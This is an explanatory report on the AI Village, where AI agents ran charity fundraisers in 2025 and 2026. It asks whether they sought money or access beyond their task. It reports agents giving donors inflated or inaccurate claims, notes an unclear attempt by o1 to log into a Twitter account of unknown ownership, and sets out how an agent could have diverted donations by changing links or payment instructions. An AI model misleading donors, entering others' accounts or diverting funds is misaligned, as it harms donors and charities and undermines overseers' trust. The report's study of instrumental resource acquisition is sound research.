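# How AI agents raised money for charity in the AI Village, and whether any sought resources for themselves

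## The experiment and its two charity campaigns

The AI Village is an experiment in which AI agents, each with its own computer, share a group chat and pursue goals on the open internet while anyone can watch. Each agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that runs in a loop so that it can click, type, run commands and send messages. The Village opened in April 2025 with four agents, whose first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. A year later, a newer group of agents received the same task. The first campaign raised $1,984 and the second raised $510.

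Neither campaign raised a large sum. The campaigns matter more because the agents had to open accounts, use websites meant for humans, ask strangers for money and record what came in. Since the 2000s, some researchers have argued that capable AI agents will tend to gather money and access, whatever their original goal. There are few public records of real agents working with real money that could be used to check this.

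### Who runs the Village and who pays for it

AI Digest, a website that explains and demonstrates what AI systems can do, runs the Village. It is a project of Sage, a US charity that also makes forecasting tools. In June 2025 the team had three members, according to AI Digest's funding appeal *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*. Adam Binksmith was the director, Zak Miller led the work on the Village, and Shoshannah Tekofsky ran outreach. Tekofsky has since written many of the reports on the agents' behaviour. The team sets the goals, gives the agents accounts and can step in when something goes wrong.

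Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, pitched the idea to Sage in August 2024. As Tekofsky recounts in *Season 1 Recap*, he proposed giving each of 100 agents a computer, letting them pursue their own goals in their own ways, and streaming the whole process. The operators tried the format with four agents and one shared goal. They had considered telling the agents to make as much money as possible, but chose charity fundraising because the agents had no bank accounts.

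Philanthropies and private donors fund the work. Open Philanthropy recommended a $550,000 grant to Sage for AI Digest, as part of its funding for work on risks from advanced AI. For 2025, AI Digest also listed $20,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and an expected $100,000 from the Foresight Institute for the Village itself. Kokotajlo, who advises the project, also donated $100,000. All of this went to the operators' budget and is separate from the money the agents raised.

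Running the agents has become more expensive as their number has grown. In mid-2025 AI Digest budgeted $50,000 a year for model use across the Village and its other demonstrations. By June 2026 the Village alone cost roughly $10,000 a month in computing and infrastructure, according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*. It had more than 15 agents by then. Later that year, Kozobarich reported in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that 27 agents were running eight hours a day.

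### One cycle of an agent's operation

Each cycle begins when the Village's server sends the model a prompt. According to Binksmith, the prompt starts with a text written by the operators that explains the agent's situation and tools, with a reminder of the current goal. Next comes the agent's memory, which is text the agent wrote earlier. The prompt ends with recent messages from the group chat and the agent's own recent actions, along with the reasoning it wrote down as it took them.

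The model replies in a fixed format that picks one tool from the menu and fills in the details, such as a click at certain coordinates, text to type, or a message to the chat. The server carries out the instruction on the agent's Linux computer and takes a screenshot. That screenshot goes into a new prompt, and the loop repeats until the day's session ends. A sign-up form with half a dozen fields can easily take a dozen turns or more, and the agent could misclick at each one.

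The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its prompt, tools and memory. It is nearly the same for every agent, except that Gemini models get a few extra reminders about clicking, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which cannot process images, works through text commands alone. The goal reappears in every prompt, so an agent that does something the goal does not seem to require has not simply forgotten the goal.

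A poor scaffold could make capable models perform badly. To check for this, the operators added a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 to the Village, using a scaffold based on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Over four months, they noticed no major difference between the two copies. This is an impression from one pair of agents, and it has little bearing on the spring of 2025, when both the models and the scaffold were older. But it makes the Village's own software less likely to be the main cause of the agents' failures in the 2026 campaign.

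### Memory, and how an agent forgets an account

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a few hours of screenshots and chat would fill it. The scaffold therefore encourages each agent to use a "consolidate" tool after every 40 actions. The agent then gets a prompt to write down everything it wants to remember from the session. The scaffold appends this note to the agent's existing memory and starts a new session, in which the agent sees the updated memory but not the events it describes. When the memory grows past a certain length, the agent has to shorten it. The operators encourage it to keep as much information as it can and reject extremely short rewrites. The memory carries over from one goal to the next.

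An agent can lose track of an account at either step. Suppose it opens a Twitter account. A week later the account still exists on Twitter's servers, but the agent is connected to it mostly by a line of text containing a user name, perhaps a password, and a reason for having the account. If the agent leaves that line out of a note or cuts it in a rewrite, later prompts may contain no trace of the account, and the agent carries on as if it had none. Binksmith writes that an agent sometimes forgets it has a Twitter account and never tweets again.

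An agent can recover such a fact if another agent mentions it or if the agent finds its own old work. It can also ask a history search tool about a range of dates, and a second model reads the chat from that period and answers. But the agent will search only if it suspects that something is missing.

Consolidation also distorts what it keeps. Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, points out that after enough summaries only the conclusion survives, without the doubts attached to it, and the agent then treats it as settled. Tekofsky describes an example from the 2026 campaign in *More capable AI, less money raised*. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that agents on a social network for AI agents were mostly talking to themselves in circles, so it wrote down which threads to avoid. Compression turned this note into a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

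This matters to anyone looking in the agents' memories for signs of their goals. An agent that opens a second account on a site may have forgotten the first, and an alarming sentence about money or access may originally have been mundane.

### The two campaigns side by side

The operators number the Village's days, so most calendar dates have to be calculated. AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026) gives 23 March 2026 as Day 356, which makes Day 1 2 April 2025. In the public timeline, AI Digest also dates the first goal from 2 April, but Binksmith says the Village began on 1 April.

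| | 2025 campaign | 2026 campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2 April to 9 May 2025 (Days 1 to 38) | 1 or 2 April to 24 April 2026 (Day 388) |
| Goal | "Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can for it" | "collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as possible for it" (as one of the agents restated it) |
| Charities | Helen Keller International, Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders (MSF) |
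| Models at the start | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Changes midway | GPT-4.1 for GPT-4o (15 April); o3 for o1 (16 April); Gemini 2.5 Pro for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24 April) | Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 joined by 22 April |
| Hours run | 66 | About 70 |
| Could the public write in the chat? | Yes | No |
| Sum raised | $1,984 ($1,481 and $503) | $510 from 17 donors |

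The start of the 2026 campaign is the least certain date in the table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) launched the appeal to Effective Altruism Forum readers on what it called the Village's one-year anniversary, which is 1 or 2 April depending on which day is counted as the Village's first. By Day 367, 3 April, the agents were already reporting $65 in donations. Their first deadline was 2 pm Pacific time on 10 April, but they continued for two more weeks.

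The 2026 campaign ran for an estimated 68 or 72 hours, based on four hours each weekday over 17 or 18 weekdays. This fits with Tekofsky's remark that the operators wanted to run the newer models for a similar length of time. The timeline's "agent hours" seem to be hours on the clock, not multiplied by the number of agents, because a five-day week at four hours a day appears there as 20 agent hours, even with about a dozen agents running.

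Accounts of the 2025 campaign differ on whether it lasted 30 days or 38. The campaign ran from 2 April to 9 May, which is 38 calendar days. Tekofsky reports 30 days at about two hours a day, and 60 hours of footage. The period has 28 weekdays, so 30 is probably a rounded count of the days the agents ran. This is uncertain because her numbering of the model changes follows neither count consistently. She puts the replacement of GPT-4o on the 12th day, although it was the 14th calendar day, but she puts the replacement of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 23rd, which matches the calendar. The 66 hours on the timeline are a safer basis for calculating running time than either number of days.

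#### Which agents took part

Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on the 2025 campaign from beginning to end. The operators replaced the other three agents with newer models as these came out, and each new model had to learn the state of the campaign from scratch, according to AI Digest's page on the goal, whose summary Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. The agents could therefore lose track of accounts and logins through a change of model as well as through consolidation.

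For 2026 the sources disagree about how many agents took part. *FINAL COUNTDOWN* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), a post on the programmers' site DEV Community, lists a team of four: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), from the same account, gives the number as 12. Twelve seems to be the number of agents in the whole Village. Since at least March the operators had split the agents between two chat rooms, #best for the most capable model from each leading company and #rest for the others. During the fundraiser the agents in #rest were playing a role-playing game that the Village had built, and AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* shows them levelling up their characters.

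The 2026 team is therefore better described as four agents, with two late arrivals. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, joined for the last few days and, in Tekofsky's judgement, achieved nothing notable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, a summary that may not be impartial because a copy of the same model was one of the campaigners.

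#### Who could write in the chat

From April to August 2025, any viewer could post in the agents' group chat. Viewers helped the agents when they got stuck, sent them on errands and sometimes trolled them, and the operators had to introduce moderation earlier than planned. Some of what looks like the agents' initiative came from viewers. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its Twitter profile picture at a viewer's suggestion, according to Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village*. Once newer models could manage without help, the operators closed the chat to the public so that the agents' strategies would more likely be their own.

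The 2026 agents still had contact with people, who could email them or comment on their posts. One regular supporter suggested that they make a game and told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel. The operators also sent one to four steering messages in a typical week, Binksmith reports, not counting the one that set the goal. The agents needed the operators' approval before contacting anyone who had not written to them first.

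Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) describe the human role in the Village as "setup-only" in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, a survey of long tests of AI agents in real settings. This is roughly right for the later Village, but it overstates how independently the agents worked in spring 2025, when an audience was present throughout the campaign.

Donations in 2026 fell to about a quarter of the 2025 total. Tekofsky thinks this was mainly because fewer people followed along, partly because they could no longer join in, and viewers had been the main source of donations in 2025. The drop is therefore poor evidence about which models were better fundraisers, and no evidence about what else they might have wanted.

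### Resource acquisition beyond the task

Resource acquisition beyond the task means getting or keeping money, access or accounts that the assigned goal does not call for. A fundraising task calls for a donation page, since nobody can give without one, and for a Twitter account to publicise it. A wallet whose balance the agent could spend on its own computing time would fall outside the task, as would a login that the agent made an effort to keep after the campaign despite having no further use for it. The definition includes keeping because an agent can obtain something for a good reason and then fail to give it up. It concerns what an agent does, so one can apply it without deciding whether a language model wants anything.

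The reason to look for such conduct is an argument called instrumental convergence. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro considers a system that chooses actions by how well they serve its goal. Whatever the goal, acting and computing take space, time, matter and energy, so having more of these nearly always helps. Omohundro concluded that even a robot whose only goal was to win at chess would try to acquire resources unless its designers took specific steps to prevent it. Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some intermediate aims, including self-preservation and resource acquisition, improve the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. J. Dmitri Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that decision theory supports much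 less than this. Gallow asks which choices agents with randomly selected desires would tend to favour. Such agents lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires and leave more options open later, but Gallow finds no general lean towards acquiring resources. A defender of Bostrom can reply that money is the most familiar way of keeping options open, but that reply has to be made case by case, because getting money also takes time and rules out other things the agent could have done.

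The operators told the agents to raise money, so the fundraising itself is no evidence for either side of this dispute. The evidence has to come from choices the goal left open: whether donations went straight to the charity or through something an agent controlled, whether the agents opened more accounts than the campaign needed, and what an agent did when somebody offered it money. The websites, accounts and donors were real, so the agents had real opportunities to gain resources for themselves, and nobody had to script a temptation that a model might recognise as a test.

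A lack of attempts by the agents to gain resources for themselves would be more meaningful if they were capable of succeeding. In 2025, several could not reliably address an email and typed the subject line into the recipient field. They would have struggled to amass anything even if they had tried. The 2026 agents built websites, produced a promotional video and posted in great volume to other agents' platforms, so a lack of such attempts would be more meaningful in their case.

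## Choosing the charity and the donation platform

On the first day of the 2025 campaign, the agents picked a charity and opened a web page to collect donations for it. These choices determined who would benefit from the donations and who would hold them before they reached the charity. If the agents had picked a cause that funded AI computing, or a page that sent donations to its organiser, the campaign could have given them resources of their own.

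### Helen Keller International and the $3,500 figure

Binksmith reports that the agents began with web searches and Google Docs, and that o1 made a spreadsheet to compare charities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked at a Forbes list of the charities that receive the most private donations, with Feeding America, Good360 and St. Jude at the top, according to AI Digest's profile, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*. It also studied the recommendations of GiveWell, a nonprofit that estimates how much good charities do per dollar. The agents followed GiveWell's advice and chose Helen Keller International, which works against malnutrition and blindness. Tekofsky dates the choice, the donation page and the Twitter account to the first day.

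GiveWell recommends Helen Keller International for one programme, vitamin A supplementation. Health workers give vitamin A to children under five, usually twice a year, because a deficiency makes children more likely to die of infections. On Day 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited a cost of "$3,500 per life saved", as AI Digest records, and o1 arrived at the same number.

That number matches GiveWell's own. The table shows GiveWell's published average cost per life saved for each of its four top charities. The January 2025 figures, from GiveWell (2021), were current during the campaign. The February 2024 figures come from an earlier version of the same page, and the latest from GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*.

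| Charity | Programme | February 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller International | Vitamin A supplements | $5,000 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Malaria Consortium | Preventive malaria medicine | $5,000 | $4,500 | $4,000 |
| New Incentives | Cash incentives for childhood vaccination | $5,000 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | Mosquito nets | $5,500 | $5,500 | $5,500 |

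In April 2025, Helen Keller International had the lowest average cost per death averted of the four charities, but a year earlier it was tied with two others. GiveWell averages the cost over its past grants and rounds up to the nearest $500, so new grants can change the order. The cost also varies by country, from about $1,000 to $8,500 according to GiveWell's *Helen Keller International's Vitamin A Supplementation Program* (2024). GiveWell still gave that range in April 2026, in its podcast episode *Scrutinizing One of Our Longest-Funded Programs*. GiveWell does not treat the charity with the lowest average as the best place for the next donation. Its research was a good reason to pick one of the four, but a weaker reason to pick Helen Keller International over the other three.

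The agents went beyond that research when they wrote to donors. *Claude's fundraiser for Helen Keller International*, their JustGiving page, set a goal of $3,500, "enough to potentially save one child's life", and said the supplements reduced child mortality by up to 24%. GiveWell expects at most half that, about 4% to 12%, in the countries where it funds the programme. It thinks the original trials showed a reduction of about 20%, but is unsure how well they apply now that child health has improved.

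### Malaria Consortium and the European donors

The agents later opened a second page, for Malaria Consortium, which gives children preventive medicine during the months when malaria is most common. They explained on the JustGiving page, *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium*, that cross-border restrictions prevented supporters in the EU from giving to the first campaign. By 23 April, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory listed three gifts there in European currencies (£20, £100 and €50) and one of $40.

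The restriction itself is less clear. The registration number on the second page has nine digits, like a US tax number, and the total is in dollars, so the page probably belonged to Malaria Consortium's US arm. If it did, the European donors were still giving to a US charity, so something else, perhaps the currencies the first page accepted, had stopped them from donating there.

The agents also got the cost of saving a life wrong, crediting GiveWell with an estimate of about $3,500 for Malaria Consortium when the figure was $4,500. AI Digest's profile *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the agent's memory gave about $3,500 for both charities, so the agents probably carried the number over from the first page. The mistake made the charity look better and may have brought in a few more donations, but it gained the agents nothing else.

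JustGiving warned visitors to this page that a charity may spend donations on any of its work, whatever the organiser has promised. If the same rule applied to the first page, Helen Keller International did not have to spend those donations on vitamin A. The charity also tests eyesight and hands out glasses in US schools, and GiveWell's $3,500 figure does not apply to that work.

### Doctors Without Borders

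In 2026 the agents explained their choice much less thoroughly. gemini-3-1-pro reported in *We are 5 AI Agents who built a 29-page Charity Website* that the team had chosen MSF unanimously. On the donation page, *AI Village Turns 1*, the agents praised the charity's medical care in over 70 countries and its independence from political, economic and religious agendas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, many of whom care about cost-effectiveness, that emergency care in conflict zones was among the highest-impact uses of donations "according to EA-aligned analysis", but did not say whose analysis it meant.

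MSF is not one of GiveWell's four top charities, but that does not make it a poor choice. GiveWell looks for programmes with strong evidence from trials, which is hard to get for emergency surgery in a war zone. The goal was also to raise as much money as possible, and a famous name may help with that more than a low cost per life. But the 2026 agents did not support their claim about effectiveness, whereas the 2025 agents had at least started from a real estimate.

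Neither choice benefited the agents, although donations to Sage, itself a charity, could have bought them more running time. AI Digest mentions no AI organisation among the candidates in its accounts of the 2025 research, and the 2026 agents also picked a medical charity. This is only mild evidence that the agents were not seeking resources for themselves, because the idea may never have come up.

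### Opening the donation pages

JustGiving, a fundraising website owned by the software company Blackbaud, lets individuals in the United States raise money for any verified charity. It explains this to charities that receive an unexpected cheque. The charity does not have to agree. JustGiving told visitors to the second page that Malaria Consortium had neither consented to the appeal nor reviewed its text.

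To open a fundraising page on JustGiving, an organiser logs in, confirms that the money is for a registered charity, searches for the charity, gives the occasion and chooses a web address, according to JustGiving's *How to create a Fundraising Page*. The account also needs a first and a last name, according to *Unable to complete your profile*, and "Claude Sonnet" provides both. JustGiving says its anti-money-laundering policy requires identity checks on organisers only when the money goes to them. For an ordinary charity appeal, it checks the charity instead, asking for the details of two trustees or directors, with photo ID and proof of address. An agent without a passport or a bank account can therefore run an appeal for a charity.

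Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened the first fundraising page. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trying to open one at the same time but got stuck at the sign-up form on a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. The test asked it to tick a box marked "I'm not a robot", and viewers in the chat told it that ticking the box was its own decision. According to AI Digest's profile, it tried several times and concluded each time that it could not complete the check. Tekofsky, however, describes the Claude models as refusing to tick the box. The difference matters because a refusal would mean that an agent gave up access to an account rather than make a false statement, while a failed attempt shows only a lack of skill. Tekofsky does not explain how Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through the sign-up.

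This didn't hurt the campaign, which needed only one page for each charity. According to AI Digest's profile *o1*, o1 was waiting in mid-April for the two Claudes to research Zeffy, another donation platform. But the agents stayed with JustGiving, and they linked to the same two pages in their final forum appeal on 9 May, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*

In 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 created the main donation page, this time on Every.org, under the user name "Claude Opus 46 Model". Every.org is open to ordinary users, and MSF's profile there, *Doctors Without Borders/Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF)*, also lists an appeal called "Slag for good" and another from a group of NetHack players. Claude Sonnet 4.6 advertised the site's 0% platform fee. The agents also sent donors to MSF's pages on DonorDrive, software charities use to host their supporters' appeals themselves. A link to the charity's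 own system may have reassured people who distrusted a page in an AI model's name, but hardly anyone used it. In AI Village's *We hit $205 raised!*, the agents reported $205 from Every.org and nothing from DonorDrive on Day 373. The Every.org page eventually raised $505 of the campaign's $510 total.

### Fees and payouts

JustGiving's charges depend on how it pays the charity. Many US gifts go through the Blackbaud Giving Fund, a donor-advised fund, which is a charity that accepts a gift and then grants the money to the charity the donor named. JustGiving charges no platform fee on these gifts but deducts 2.9% for card processing. Charities that use Blackbaud's own payment service lose 5% plus a card charge, unless the donor adds money to cover the 5%. The charity gets less than the full gift in both cases, so the agents were wrong to promise on the Malaria Consortium page that "100% of your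 donation" would go to the charity.

JustGiving sends the money automatically and tells organisers they do not need to do anything. It pays UK charities weekly and US charities usually monthly. The money goes into the charity's bank account if the charity has supplied its details. Otherwise, JustGiving may post a cheque.

Every.org is a US charity that receives each donation, issues the receipt and then passes the money on to the recipient charity. If the recipient has connected a bank account, Every.org normally pays it weekly. Otherwise, Every.org pays through PayPal or a partner charity, generally once a month. Card companies normally take a share even when the platform fee is 0%. DonorDrive's customer is the charity, which arranges the payments and the software costs. A supporter who opens a page there supplies an appeal and has no account that receives the money.

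### Following a $50 gift

The table shows the path of a hypothetical $50 donation to Helen Keller International from someone who saw a tweet by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025, assuming the money went through the Blackbaud Giving Fund.

| Step | Who holds the money | What an agent could redirect |
|---|---|---|
| An agent posts a donation link | The donor, $50 | The whole gift, by linking to a different page or a wallet |
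| The donor reads the page | The donor, $50 | The whole gift, by writing other payment instructions into the appeal |
| The donor pays by card | JustGiving, $50 | Nothing |
| JustGiving deducts $1.45 for processing | The Blackbaud Giving Fund, $48.55 | Nothing |
| The fund pays the charity | Helen Keller International, $48.55 | Nothing, unless the agent had taken over the charity's JustGiving account and passed the checks on its bank details |

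Money given through Every.org takes much the same route, with Every.org replacing both JustGiving and the fund. An agent could also have chosen a different charity when it opened the page, but the money would still have gone to a registered charity.

Agents therefore had a realistic chance to divert money only before the donor paid. They wrote the posts and controlled the accounts that published them, and in 2026 they also ran a campaign website, so they could have changed a donation link at any time. The appeals they published on the Effective Altruism Forum in both years link to the charity pages. The totals on those pages cannot rule out diversion, because a diverted gift would never have reached the platform. To detect it, someone would have to check the links and ask donors where they paid.

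Once a donor had paid, the agents could edit or close the page, but they could not withdraw the money. In April 2026, gemini-3-1-pro wrote in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, "We agents never touch the money," which is correct for gifts made through these pages. The post's claim that 100% of the funds went directly to MSF was overstated, because Every.org receives the donations first and card fees may reduce them.

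The statement is weak evidence of the agents' restraint, because the platforms would not have let any organiser handle the money. Other sites have similar arrangements. On GoFundMe, for example, the organiser of a charity fundraiser does not set up the bank transfers or handle the funds. The agents did choose this kind of page, however, and the other kinds would have worked very differently.

### Crowdfunding pages and crypto wallets

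JustGiving also offers personal crowdfunding pages, where the organiser can hold, move or withdraw the money. At the start of the form, JustGiving asks whether the appeal is for a registered charity. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had answered no and opened a crowdfunding page, the page's owner could have withdrawn the $50.

An agent would have had trouble collecting the money. The page's owner has to verify an identity and a bank account, then wait until 14 days after the first donation, according to JustGiving's *How do I withdraw funds from my page*. The page can take donations before the owner passes these checks, but if the owner still hasn't passed them, JustGiving freezes the page after 30 days, then cancels it and refunds the donors after 60, according to its *How do I verify my account*. An agent acting alone would therefore have lost the $50 within about two months. To keep it, the agent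 would have needed a person willing to lend a name and a bank account, or forged documents good enough to pass the checks. The charity page was thus also the practical choice, and an agent that wanted money for itself might well have chosen it too.

A cryptocurrency wallet has none of these obstacles. A program can create one in seconds without a name or a bank, and whoever has its secret key can send the money anywhere. It was the most realistic way for an agent to hold a donation itself. Someone offered the 2025 agents cryptocurrency in the last days of the campaign, but the agents did not need their own wallet to accept it for the charity. According to JustGiving's *Are cryptocurrency donations available to all charities and nonprofits worldwide?*, the platform can take cryptocurrency for UK charities and most US ones, and it pays the charity as it would for a card donation.

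## Opening accounts and gaining access

Besides a donation page, the agents needed accounts to publicise it. The operators gave them some access at the start, and the agents opened the other accounts themselves, often on sites built for people. Several of those sites try to keep automated users out.

### What the operators supplied

In both campaigns, each agent had its own Linux computer and a Google Workspace account, which includes Gmail, Docs and Drive. The agents were drafting emails in Gmail on the first day of the 2025 campaign. AI Digest's *o3* shows that their addresses were at the Village's own domain, so the operators could presumably reset or close the accounts. According to Tekofsky, the agents did not work out until Day 35 that each had a separate computer.

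The Google account was the most useful of these because agents could use it to open others. It gave an agent an address for confirmation emails, and many websites accept "Sign in with Google" instead of a new password. Binksmith writes that some agents used their Google accounts to join Twitter, the newsletter site Substack and the merchandise service Printful. This makes it hard to separate the access agents were given from the access they gained themselves. An agent that joined a site through Google had opened that account itself, but it could have lost access if the operators had closed the Google account.

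The agents later gained access to GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Binksmith's 2026 list of what each agent receives includes a GitHub account and membership of the Village's GitHub organisation, but gives no starting date. AI Digest describes the agents struggling with GitHub logins in October 2025, five months after the first campaign, and its accounts of that campaign do not mention GitHub. The organisation also has a token (a secret string that a program uses instead of a user name and password) for Cloudflare, a web hosting company. The agents share this token to publish websites that need databases.

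This made a large difference to the 2026 campaign, because the agents could put up a 29-page website without opening an account or passing a bot check. They published it through GitHub Pages, so they may not have needed the Cloudflare token for it.

### The accounts of the 2025 campaign

The table lists the accounts that the agents opened or tried to get into during the first campaign. "Not reported" in the third column means that neither Tekofsky nor AI Digest names anyone who suggested the account. The agents probably thought of most of these accounts themselves, but viewers were posting in the chat throughout.

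| Service | Agent | Who suggested it | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustGiving | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not reported | Collect donations | Opened on the first day |
| JustGiving | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not reported | Collect donations | Never got past the CAPTCHA |
| Twitter | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not reported | Publicise the campaign | 177 followers by 23 April; out of use on the last day |
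| Twitter | GPT-4.1 | Not reported | Not reported | Agent abandoned the sign-up |
| Twitter, "@monadguy" | o1 | Not reported | Not reported | Twitter blocked the login |
| Reddit | o1 | The agents, who divided up the platforms | Build a reputation, then post appeals | Reddit suspended it as a bot |
| Effective Altruism Forum | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not reported | Appeal for donations | Final appeal still online |
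| Phantom, then MetaMask (crypto wallets) | GPT-4o | Not reported | Accept donations in cryptocurrency | Stuck at Phantom's PIN screen; installed MetaMask |
| OnlyFans | Not named | Viewers | Not reported | Attempted; no working page reported |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only agent to keep up a social media presence. The others were each supposed to take a platform, but their accounts failed early or they gave up. GPT-4.1, for instance, took on the job of creating a Twitter account and then dropped it.

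Of the accounts in the table, only a crypto wallet could have let an agent hold donations itself. AI Digest's *GPT-4o* describes the agent spending days on Phantom's "Create a PIN" screen without managing to enter one. The agent then switched to MetaMask and declared success after installing the software. Users must still generate a secret key to create a wallet after installing MetaMask, and AI Digest does not report that GPT-4o did this or that anyone sent it money.

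### Bot checks and suspensions

As mentioned with the donation pages, there is disagreement over whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to tick the "I'm not a robot" box or tried and failed to get past it. Failure is somewhat more likely, given how these boxes work. Ticking one is partly a declaration, but the software usually also checks the browser and how the user behaves, and it can respond with a picture puzzle, so an agent could tick the box and still not get through. The repeated attempts that AI Digest describes also fit a failure better than a refusal on principle.

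Reddit was harder to use. Its users earn karma, a score based on other people's votes, and many of its forums reject posts from accounts with too little of it. o1 planned to earn karma by commenting and post the appeal later, roughly as an honest newcomer would, although its comments were a means to promotion. AI Digest describes repeated attempts to post comments that only o1 could see, possibly because Reddit's spam filter was hiding them. o1 finally posted a visible comment on a thread that compared it favourably with o3-mini, another OpenAI model. The comment began "I am o1" and thanked the other user for the mention, so o1 was not pretending to be human. Reddit suspended the account for being a bot before o1 could use it for the fundraiser.

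GPT-4o tried to reach Reddit on several days, but a network security block stopped it each time. Such a block applies to the connection, not to one account, so a second account would probably not have helped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported both the block and o1's suspension to the operators' help address, after restarting a couple of times because it had typed into the wrong fields. GPT-4o then noted in its memory that it was shifting towards Twitter because of the problems with Reddit.

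After losing access to Reddit, the agents asked for help and went elsewhere. AI Digest mentions no attempt to disguise their connection or return under another name. This counts slightly in their favour, but they were having trouble even sending email, and most of them lacked the skill to evade Reddit's defences.

#### The "@monadguy" login

o1's attempt to get into a Twitter account called "@monadguy" is harder to judge, because AI Digest does not say whose account it was. The handle has no obvious connection with the campaign. In a message to the group, o1 reported that it had "continued trying" to log in, this time without Google's sign-on, and had again reached a screen headed "Suspicious login prevented". Twitter offered to verify the login by text message or backup code, and o1 ended the session without getting in.

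o1 or a teammate may have created the account, a viewer may have offered it to the agents, or it may have belonged to someone who had not agreed to o1 using it. The first two explanations are slightly more likely because o1 described its attempts openly and treated the block as a technical problem. But an agent that had misunderstood whose account it was might write the same message. If the owner had not given permission, this would be the most serious entry in the table, and o1 would have failed to gain access only because the login was blocked. Without knowing who owned the account, it would be a mistake to count this as an attempted break-in or as harmless.

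### The accounts of the 2026 campaign

The agents already had accounts on many platforms when the second campaign began. In the week from 23 March 2026, just before the fundraiser, the operators had given them the goal of interacting with AI agents outside the Village. By the end of that week, the agents had working accounts on more than eight agent platforms, including The Colony, ClawPrint and 4claw, according to AI Digest. The operators had also asked whether the agents wanted outside agents to be able to reach them after the goal ended, which gave them a reason to keep the accounts. The agents then used these accounts for the charity.

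| Service | Agent | Who suggested it | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every.org | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not reported | Collect donations | Main donation page |
| YouTube | GPT-5.4 | A supporter, Minuteandone | Publish campaign videos | Channel opened; two videos |
| Twitter | GPT-5.4 | Not reported | Updates and answers to questions | About 10 followers |
| Dev.to | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not reported | Progress reports for programmers | Stayed in use |
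| Hashnode (blogs for programmers) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not reported | Publicise the campaign | Moderators deleted its post |
| Effective Altruism Forum | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not reported | Announce the campaign | One introductory comment |
| Effective Altruism Forum | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not reported | Report the totals | Two comments, both voted down |
| ClawPrint | Claude Opus 4.6 | The agents, during the previous goal | Meet other agents, then promote the campaign | Wrote nearly all the comments on the site |
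| 4claw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The agents, during the previous goal | Same | Stayed in use |
| The Colony | Several | The agents, during the previous goal | Same | Stayed in use; DeepSeek-V3.2 lost its key |
| Moltbook | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not reported | Not reported | An outsider verified it |

The 4claw row is inferred from Tekofsky's statement that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was active on "agent 4chan", a reference to the anonymous message board 4chan. 4claw is the site on the agents' list that fits this description. The agents also used AICQ, another service for agents, to publish their totals in a form that programs could read.

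The agents sometimes overlooked access they already had. GPT-5.4 had a Google account from the operators, which is all a YouTube channel requires, but it assumed that it could not open a channel. Minuteandone, the campaign's most active supporter, told it that it could, and AI Digest reports that GPT-5.4 then published the campaign on YouTube. Tekofsky credits Claude Opus 4.6 with making the promotional video.

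On the Effective Altruism Forum, the agents posted as labelled bots. Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) has "(bot)" after its name and identifies itself in its comments as an AI Village agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also begins its introduction by saying what it is. Labelling avoids the problem o1 had on Reddit, which treated automation itself as the offence, but readers may still not welcome the comments.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did not succeed on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, or on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Tekofsky reports that it learned there that its writing did not look human. LessWrong has barred first-time writers from using any AI text in their submissions, which rules out any first post written by an agent, however good. It has since updated that policy, which also has a separate section on posts by AI agents.

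#### Sites that expect agents

An agent usually signs up to an agent platform by sending commands to the site's programming interface, which returns a key. The Colony is one example. ColonistOne, an AI agent that does the platform's marketing, describes it as a community where agents post, discuss and vote, and has released free software to make joining easier. ColonistOne also reports being active on more than 120 agent platforms, which is many more accounts than the Village agents appear to have.

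Agents can get an account key easily, but they can also easily lose it. The key is a long, meaningless string, and an agent that drops it from its memory can no longer prove that it owns the account. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost the key to its Colony account and spent a good deal of time trying to recover it.

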